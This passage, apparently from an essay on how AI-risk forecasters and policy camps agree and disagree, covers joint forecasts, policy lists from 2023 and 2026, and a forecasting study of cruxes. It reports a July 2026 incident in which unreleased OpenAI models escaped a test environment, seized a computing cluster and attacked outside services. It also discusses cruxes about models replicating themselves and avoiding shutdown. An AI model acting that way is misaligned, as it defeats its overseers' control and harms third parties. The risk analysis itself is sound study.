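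The project grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen went there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. This is a good way to find common ground, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the two camps agree, because the six chose the questions themselves and could reword a sentence until nobody objected. They were also willing collaborators rather than a representative sample of either camp.

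They agreed on several forecasts:

- Before "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do but faster and more cheaply, AI will mostly work as a tool and will not operate autonomously for long periods.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI systems may outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which were leading models in 2025.
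- At the end of 2029, AI systems may still be unreliable at chores such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year people will still do most jobs, and AI systems will not be able to discover new science independently.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted the 2029 forecast "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

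All six wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and governments to strengthen whistleblower protections and build technical expertise. They agreed that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good. But they also thought that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

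All six accepted that alignment is unsolved and deserves research money, and that nobody should rely on it as the only line of defence. They disagree about whether people can control advanced AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor think other kinds of control can provide much of the protection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had written that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both sides can therefore support more alignment research, although one considers it helpful and the other indispensable.

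### After the forecasts failed

Some of the shared forecasts proved wrong within a year. By August 2026 AI was regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics, as Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, so the forecast about independent discovery had failed more than two years early. The expectation that AI would mostly work as a tool has also held up poorly. In a longer version of the same work, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a project in which models from the AI company Anthropic proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked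 outside services.

The forecasters' timelines also shortened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. An automated coder is not strong AGI, so these changes do not refute the joint forecast for 2029, but they make it harder to sustain an agreement that half of the group had only barely accepted.

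Most of the policy agreement did not depend on the failed forecasts. Those who wrote it had chosen measures they considered sensible in any future. Disclosure, whistleblower protection and government expertise are at least as useful if AI improves faster than expected. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor still listed transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground.

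The agreement about the spread of AI depends more on beliefs about what AI is. Its reasoning was that people would benefit immediately and learn about AI's risks as they used it, which is easier to accept if AI is mainly a tool. The jointly supported ban on autonomous control explicitly applies to current systems, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that it might make sense to hand over important decisions once an AI has been rigorously shown to be safe. The sooner very capable systems arrive, the sooner governments will face the questions on which the six disagree. The shared policies could then cover less of what a government has to decide, even if the list stayed the same.

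### Agreement without shared reasons

Lawyers call agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized". Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges might both rule that a city must allow a march, one because she values free speech above almost everything and the other because the city broke its own permit rules.

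In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy, where some scholars focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others on the long-term dangers of much more powerful systems. They argue that this kind of agreement suits such groups when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Both groups might want researchers to think about misuse before publishing, one to prevent fraud and disinformation and the other to keep advanced AI out of dangerous hands. Both might also support rules on military AI or measures against AI-generated disinformation.

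Stix and Maas also cite a precedent from the 1950s and 1960s, when technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists. They credit these scientists with preparing the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They contrast this with nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel reduced the field to a caricature. Two cases chosen to illustrate a point cannot show how often unity works, but the first suggests that agreement on concrete goals alone can be enough.

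More recently, in May 2026, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Donald Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden, jointly called for tighter export controls on AI chips and mandatory safety audits. They wrote that they "disagree on plenty", according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

Stix and Maas warn that parties who never examine their differences may not know when their agreement will break down. The agreement is also a stopgap, and settling on one policy too early may cut short a conversation that would have led both parties to prefer another. The worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", because the parties lose the chance to argue about principles and still get no usable policy. The remedy is to agree on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete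 Ideal Theory*, is more hopeful about the long run and proposes that societies use such agreements to keep making progress while people disagree about the ideal they are heading for.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. They found concern about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance in both sets. People who write about the same problem may want different solutions, though, so this overlap shows only where agreement might be possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against groups sharing conferences and committees while talking past each other, which makes them appear united without real integration.

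### Comparing advice from 2023 and 2026

Advice can also stay the same over time. Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals were even net-positive. Two years later, in April 2023, he published 12 ideas for American policy that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk from AI. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any might prove harmful.

The Institute for Progress published its own list on 6 August 2026, in Fist, Khan and colleagues' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. The previous month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to help develop the means to "pace" AI research done by AI. The report makes 23 recommendations, which it calls "low-regret". Each had to meet five criteria. It should:

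- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is the threshold argument in words: keep C low, or make B large enough to cover it.

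| Muehlhauser (2023) | Closest match in Fist and colleagues (2026) | Still present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of frontier models and restrict some remote access to them | Help companies stop Chinese rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones | Partly |
| 2. Require security features on advanced chips | Require location checks on chips; fund research on other ways to verify their use | Partly |
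| 3. Track advanced chips and license large clusters | A chip registry, but no licences | Partly |
| 4. Track and license the development of frontier models | Reports on risks from models that companies use internally, but no licences | Partly |
| 5. Require strong information security | Security guidelines and a prototype secure data centre | Partly |
| 6. Require safety tests, some by an independent auditor | More money for government evaluation and a pool of outside evaluators | Partly |
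| 7. Fund selected research on alignment, interpretability (how models work inside) and evaluation | Government contracts for priority safety research, such as computing subsidies for alignment teams | Yes |
| 8. Fund research on defensive information security | Funding for cyber defence and for the secure data centre | Yes |
| 9. Create a narrow antitrust exemption for work on safety and security | An exemption for sharing intelligence about threats | Partly |
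| 10. Require reports of AI incidents | The same, including incidents with internal models | Yes |
| 11. Clarify developers' liability for harm | None | No |
| 12. Create means to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | None | No |

Three of the 12 ideas reappear more or less whole, seven reappear in part and two are missing. The parts that remain would mostly give the government information or fund research and defences. Most of the parts that would compel or forbid something are gone, including both kinds of licence. The advice looks stable when described broadly ("know where the chips are", "protect the models"), but it has changed a good deal in the details an official would need to draft a bill.

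The lists conflict on some subjects. Muehlhauser left out "US boosting", such as subsidies for chip factories or AI research, because he had come to think it weakly harmful on balance, partly because it would probably bring transformative AI sooner. Fist and colleagues want to extend America's lead over China, partly by making it easier to build power plants and data centres. They argue that a longer lead would give the country more time to manage the risks and more bargaining power in negotiations. This is another dispute about the sign of r. Fist and colleagues also recommend preparing for an agreement with China, whereas Muehlhauser thought global regulation necessary but had not yet seen a multilateral proposal that looked both feasible and effective.

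The two lists have different authors, so these changes don't show that anyone changed their mind. Muehlhauser wanted policies that reduce existential risk on average, even ambitious ones. Fist and colleagues wanted policies that hardly anyone would regret, and their fifth criterion alone could exclude a licensing agency. They might have produced much the same list in 2023. The overlap is more informative than the gaps because people with different aims arrived at it, though perhaps not independently. None of the 12 ideas was original to Muehlhauser, so both lists may draw on proposals that had circulated in the same policy community for years.

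Advice from the same people over time is a cleaner test. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended transparency and legal protection for researchers in April 2025, November 2025 and May 2026. AI advanced enormously over those thirteen months, though that is still a short time. Muehlhauser went from weakly favouring US boosting to weakly opposing it in about a year, and said that more analysis could change his mind again. In these two cases, the advice that lasted was for policies that few people think harmful, while it was unclear whether US boosting would do more good than harm.

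### Reasons to discount stable advice

A recommendation may last simply because it is cheap. Fist and colleagues would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. Value the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and suppose that a year's funding removes only a thousandth of the risk. The threshold is then

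$84 million ÷ (0.001 × $100 trillion) = 0.084%.

Forecasters who put the risk at 0.12% and at 20% should both support the budget, so their agreement on it is almost no evidence of how dangerous AI is. That matters little to a minister who only wants to know whether to fund the centre. But even cheap policies that both sides support are not enacted automatically. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were still waiting for concrete federal action on such measures.

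Vague advice also lasts, because people can reinterpret it as their views change. They could keep saying "Transparency is beneficial" after almost any discovery about AI. A recommendation to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as one of the bills Fist and colleagues discuss would require, could prove too slow or too burdensome. If advice that specific stays the same for several years, its stability is better evidence that it is sound.

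Recommendations may also stay the same out of habit, which is harder to rule out. Policy researchers reuse one another's proposals, and an organisation that has spent years promoting an idea has reasons to keep doing so. One way to check is to ask supporters in advance what would make them drop a recommendation. It is reassuring that Muehlhauser reversed his position on US boosting when new analyses counted against it. We lack that reassurance when a list of recommendations never changes, especially if its authors keep finding new arguments for the same items.

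Even a sound list of good policies doesn't settle how to divide a budget. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes, each costing 4 units. Securing hospital computers brings 30 units of everyday benefit and does nothing about catastrophe. Alignment research brings 5 units of everyday benefit plus 1,000 × p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. The research is worth 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 units at the sceptics' p of 0.12%, and 5 + 200 = 205 units at the worried forecasters' 20%. Both groups would put both programmes on the list, but if they had to choose one, the sceptics would fund the hospitals and the worried forecasters would fund the research. The joint essay's six signatories could easily split the same way over alignment. A list still shows which options nobody needs to fight about. Asking each signatory how they would spend an imaginary $100 million could show more about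 where they differ.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about effective altruism, gives a different reason for caution. He imagines a man who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts and then, when he learns that his listener cares about human welfare instead, claims that it is the best way to promote that too. Lewis calls this suspicious convergence. An option that is good for one aim is often fairly good for another, but the best option for one is seldom the best for both. Similarly, good runners tend to be good throwers, but the fastest runner in a large group is unlikely to throw the furthest. When someone claims that a favourite project is the best by two different standards, bias is often a likelier explanation than the claim being true.

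The proposals for power plants and data centres invite this suspicion because a think tank that promotes technological progress is recommending more AI infrastructure as one answer to the dangers of faster AI. But Lewis points out that a biased person may still be right, so the argument about time and negotiating strength should be judged on its merits. His warning also applies mainly to claims about what is *best*, and Fist and colleagues claim only that their policies are worth having under a range of assumptions, which is much less surprising. The warning would apply fully to someone who claimed that the same 23 items were the top priorities both for people who expect superintelligence within five years and for people who expect it never to arrive.

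Lewis recommends looking for beliefs that should have changed but did not. The policies shared across camps may look like an example, since they hardly changed in 2026 while forecasts of AI progress moved a lot. But if a policy is cheap enough to be worth adopting at any risk above 0.1%, someone whose estimate rises from 20% to 40% has no reason to reconsider it. The most that person should pay to remove a tenth of the risk does double, from 2% of the loss to 4%. If they would still spend the same amount on the same things, their recommendations probably did not come from the forecast.

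## Fewer and better-defined points of disagreement

People who disagree about AI can make progress by working out which questions divide them, as the two imaginary camps did when they traced their dispute over licensing to what a small laboratory could build. A disagreement has narrowed in this sense if it passes four tests:

- There are fewer questions in dispute than before.
- Both sides accept the remaining questions as decisive.
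- Evidence could settle those questions by a known date.
- Settling them would close much of the gap between the two sides.

A question can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. People on both sides may consider "Will advanced AI systems seek power?" decisive, but nobody can name a date by which evidence will settle it. Whether the American economy will grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 has a date and a clear answer, but in the one study that measured its effect, it made no difference to the typical participant's estimate of the danger.

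The estimates of 0.12% and 20% in the previous section also come from that study, an unusually thorough attempt to find questions that would pass all four tests.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments.

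The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this attempt, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

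The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

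For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every fortnight. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. All but one of the questions concerned events by 2030.

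The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth, but the debate was not the only cause. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who only corrected a typing error.

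### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the two groups might have stayed so far apart.

One possible explanation for the disagreement was that the two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments. The evidence counts moderately against this. When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that their opponents considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless. However, the organisers did not ask people whether their opponents understood them, and some participants said unprompted that their opponents did not. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there may be a deeper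 kind of understanding that takes longer to reach than the ability to summarise an argument.

The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but no single question about those years accounted for more than a small part of the gap.

Their expectations for the longer term explained more. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (88% for the median concerned participant and 90% for the median sceptic). They parted ways over what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The organisers also asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being:

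| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups are almost equally pessimistic about the next thousand years, but they still disagree about the danger before 2100. A government deciding what to do this decade has one estimate of 35% and another of less than 8%.

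Finally, the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This choice of starting point can matter more than any fact about AI. With five independent events that each have a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 3% (0.5⁵) if catastrophe requires all five, and about 97% if survival does.

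### Measuring what an answer is worth to one person

To compare possible cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A question scores highly only if the answer is uncertain and learning it would change the estimate.

In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux that has a 20% chance of turning out "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average out to the present one:

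0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

Someone who expects their forecast to be higher on average in the future should raise it now. One sceptic noticed this during the project, after guessing that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic concluded that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

The simplest way to score the crux would be the average size of the change, which is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 percentage points. But this would make nearly every question look worthless to a sceptic, whose estimate might double and still rise by only a tenth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues think that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so they use logarithms. If an answer moves someone from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, the size of the move is

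q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 10, it comes to 0.0536 for the "yes" and 0.0025 for the "no". The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is:

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

This number means little until we compare it with the most that any answer could be worth to the same person. That maximum is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The person's estimate would rise to 100% with probability 0.25 and fall to zero with probability 0.75, which gives a value of 0.244. The crux is worth 0.0127, or about 5% of that maximum.

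That was typical of the best the participants could find. At least half of the concerned participants had a question worth 5.3% of the oracle or more to them, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth 9.5% or more. But those were each person's own favourites. No question about events by 2030 did nearly as well for the median member of either group:

| Question (by 2030) | Concerned: share of the oracle's value | Sceptics: share of the oracle's value |
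|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Do most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Do evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
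| Does the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Do top superforecasters think that a technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Most of these questions matter to only one side. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2% but would not change the median sceptic's. Research on one group's main uncertainty would therefore do little to persuade the other.

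Each group also learned most from whether people like its own members had changed their minds. If people whose reasoning they trust became more or less worried, participants would probably take it as a sign that important evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow their peers. They trusted people on the other side less. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers that "if they don't convince me now", there might be no reason to follow them if they later changed their minds.

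People can disagree strongly about a question that is not a crux for any of them. For six of the study's questions, learning the answer would not have changed the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. One was whether the American government would require tests of AI systems before their release. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median sceptic 10%, one of the widest gaps in the study.

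### The best shared crux

A question can be valuable to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before, for instance if both become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also measured a question's *value of discrimination*, which is how far apart two people are now minus how far apart they would expect to be once they knew the answer, on the same logarithmic scale. It is positive if the answer should bring them closer together and negative if it should drive them further apart.

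By this measure the best question was about the evaluators' findings. More exactly, would METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can make workable plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment? With 11 people on each side there are 121 pairs of opponents, and this was the best shared crux for 49 of them. The pair in the middle of the ranking had the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

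| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a "yes" 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these by converting them to odds (0.176 and 0.460), taking the geometric mean (0.285) and converting it back, which gives 22.2%. On the logarithmic scale, the answer should reduce the pair's disagreement by 5.35%. Reducing the 22.7-point gap by that share gives 21.48, the figure they published. Averaging the gaps in percentage points instead gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7. By either method, the best shared crux in the study would narrow the gap by about one point.

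Even that point depends on how one combines the two forecasts. A "no" would make Yael less worried and narrow the gap to 19.2, while a "yes" would make her more worried and widen it by a third, to 30.3. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7, exactly what it is today, because Blake hardly moves and Yael's two possible estimates have to average out to her present one. The expected narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks.

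The answers to some questions would be expected to widen the gap between opponents. Another concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30% and gave a 20% chance that the five named alignment researchers would become much less worried. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic Claire put the risk at one in a billion and would not have moved in either case. Claire also thought the researchers were very unlikely to become much less worried, so the pair's combined forecast puts the chance of a wider gap above Riley's 80%.

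With only 11 people in each group, chance could easily have affected the ranking of the questions. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. A few questions stayed near the top, but much of the rest of the ranking was noise.

After eight weeks, the participants understood their disagreement much better but had hardly reduced it. That is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group felt they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does, a kind of progress that would not show up in a list of probabilities.

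### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions will resolve in 2030, but one may already have been answered. The question is whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Under the study's rules, a panel of experts still has to confirm that the key ideas came from prompts to an AI, and a mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit for the method.

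Few people expected this so soon. The median sceptic had given it a 20% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant 10%. As late as 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. But the result should have almost no effect on the dispute about risk. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no". The median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no".

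The best shared crux is still unresolved. The July 2026 incident in which several unreleased OpenAI models took over one of the company's computing clusters suggests that AI systems can acquire resources. But evaluators would also have to conclude that models can plan their own replication and avoid deactivation for the answer to be "yes". If the incident makes a "yes" more likely, it also makes it more likely that people like Blake and Yael will come to disagree more.

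Someone would have to ask the same 22 people again to find out whether they have updated as they predicted. There are reasons to doubt that they have. The median concerned participant expected their estimate to change little if the American government adopted at least four of Muehlhauser's 12 policy ideas (20% if it did, about 23% if it didn't). But mere signs of political and public interest in the spring of 2023 helped to lower one concerned participant's estimate from 60% to 30%, and two others' by a few points.

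The quick forecasts were also unstable. At first the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that the government would adopt four of the 12 ideas by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 65%. When participants spent about an hour on a version that required five, which should be less likely, the sceptics' median rose to 50% and the concerned group's fell to 36%. Answers also reversed direction on a question about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. In the quick round, such disasters would have raised the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk to 37%. After longer thought, they would have lowered it to 17%.

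The 2022 tournament offers another test, because 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Although the experts did better on AI, the results give little reason to trust them more about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, and people's accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-run risk. If the 2030 questions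 show the same pattern, they will not help anyone decide which side to trust about 2100.

The institute has begun to track changes of mind more directly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it describes asking its expert panel to forecast again how AI will affect society by 2040, which the panel first did in the summer of 2025. Repeating the question can show whether people changed their forecasts. To show whether they changed them as they had predicted, the institute would also need to ask them beforehand what they would conclude from particular events.

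### Maps of the disagreement

A list of separate questions leaves out how they are connected. *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, 2019) maps these connections for AI alignment in a diagram. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, such as that highly capable AI will behave like an agent pursuing goals, or that progress will come in a sudden jump. Arrows show how accepting one hypothesis affects the case for others and for different kinds of research. Two researchers who disagree about research priorities can follow the arrows back to the hypothesis where they first diverge. The diagram leaves out assumptions that most people in the field already shared. It also has no probabilities or dates, so it can't show how much a disagreement matters or when evidence might settle it.

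The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe into a series of premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports superforecasters' assessments of each one. They generally estimated lower risks than Carlsmith did, even after studying the arguments in some depth. Partly for that reason, Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of the original estimate.

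Breaking an argument into premises may reveal that there is no single crux. Suppose an argument has six premises, and that one person gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, while another gives each 60%. The first puts the conclusion at 0.8⁶, or 26%, and the second at 0.6⁶, or 5%. If new evidence then convinces both that one premise is certainly true, their estimates rise to 33% and 8%. They have settled one of their six disagreements, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 21 to 25 percentage points.

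Conditional trees add probabilities to a map. In a project related to the adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of questions chosen to be as informative as possible about AI risk. Each branch gives the probability of an event if the earlier events on the path have happened. For example, a small invented tree could have two questions: whether evaluators find dangerous abilities by 2030, and whether the leading countries agree to limit AI by 2035.

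| Dangerous abilities found? | Countries agree? | Probability of this path | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (25%) | Yes (40%) | 10% | 15% |
| Yes (25%) | No (60%) | 15% | 40% |
| No (75%) | Yes (20%) | 15% | 5% |
| No (75%) | No (80%) | 60% | 15% |

The overall risk is the average of the last column, weighted by the probability of each path:

0.10 × 15% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.60 × 15% = 17.25%.

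In this tree, the risk is 25 points lower with an agreement than without one if evaluators have found dangerous abilities, but only 10 points lower if they have not. Separate questions about evaluations and agreements would not reveal this difference. The adversarial collaboration had that limitation. Its participants never gave forecasts for two events happening together, so nobody can say how much of the gap several of its cruxes would close in combination. The drawback of trees is their size, since ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths and few people could give a considered estimate for each.

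Another approach starts with evidence that researchers already collect. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about AI that speeds up AI research. The organisers described hypothetical developments and asked what would follow from each. Such questions could show whether people disagree about what tests of AI will find or about what the findings would mean.

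### How cruxes fail

Looking for cruxes can produce more of them. In the adversarial collaboration, 23 questions (some of them close variants) were the best shared crux for at least one pair of opponents. People on the same side also drew opposite conclusions from the same answer. Some concerned participants would have become more worried if METR had found dangerous abilities, because it would mean powerful AI was arriving sooner. Others would have become less worried, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time. A question about what models can do then leads to one about whether society responds well to warnings. Participants also disagreed about the implications of the one question that extended beyond 2030, which was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it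 would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference.

People may also switch to a new crux once the old one is settled. Many arguments about AI risk rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would adopt similar intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Both sides considered this important, but when the organisers asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it by 2030, the answer was worth nothing to the median member of either group. One concerned participant thought demonstrations would be easy to produce. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one, expected more to follow, and concluded only that people would not trust AI to act on its own. If the four papers appear, the two sides will argue instead about whether the examples were realistic.

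People can honestly discover that a test measured the wrong thing, so replacing a crux isn't always evasion. It helps if both sides write down beforehand what they would conclude from each answer, as the participants did. A new crux then counts as progress only if the old one changed people's views roughly as they had predicted, or if the new one does better on the four tests.

Vague wording makes replacement easier. An online reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that one interpretation of the criteria for the best shared crux was much harder to meet than the rest. If a model needs specialised hardware, meeting that interpretation would require work that takes a team of human engineers. Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same words. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned person might imagine a system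 defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory result that only technically qualifies. They would then appear to disagree about what the event means, even if they would react the same way to any particular case.

Cruxes are hardest to use when people can't check them in time. Whether an AI far more capable than humans would keep the goals its designers gave it may be unclear until someone builds one, and by then the answer may come too late to be useful. People can check on a set date whether their peers have changed their minds by 2030, but that question leaves open what evidence would change the peers' minds. Even when both sides accept a date, the outcome may test only one side's view. If people are still clearly in charge of the world in 2045, the median concerned participant will have been wrong about something important, but the median sceptic, who expects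 AI to take over that role in 2450, will have learned very little.

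## Changes of vocabulary, framing and argument

People sometimes seem to have learned something when they have only adopted a new term for an old idea. A *framing change* is a change of words or categories that leaves forecasts, recommendations and cruxes as they were. The *translation test* helps detect one. It consists of restating the old claim in the new words and checking whether any of the three differs.

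Suppose a researcher says in 2023 that there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, and in 2026 that there is a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2035. If she uses both terms for a system that can do nearly all office work, only her vocabulary has changed. But if by superintelligence she means a system far more capable than any person, her forecast has changed too, because she now expects AI to advance much faster.

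### Barring the disputed word

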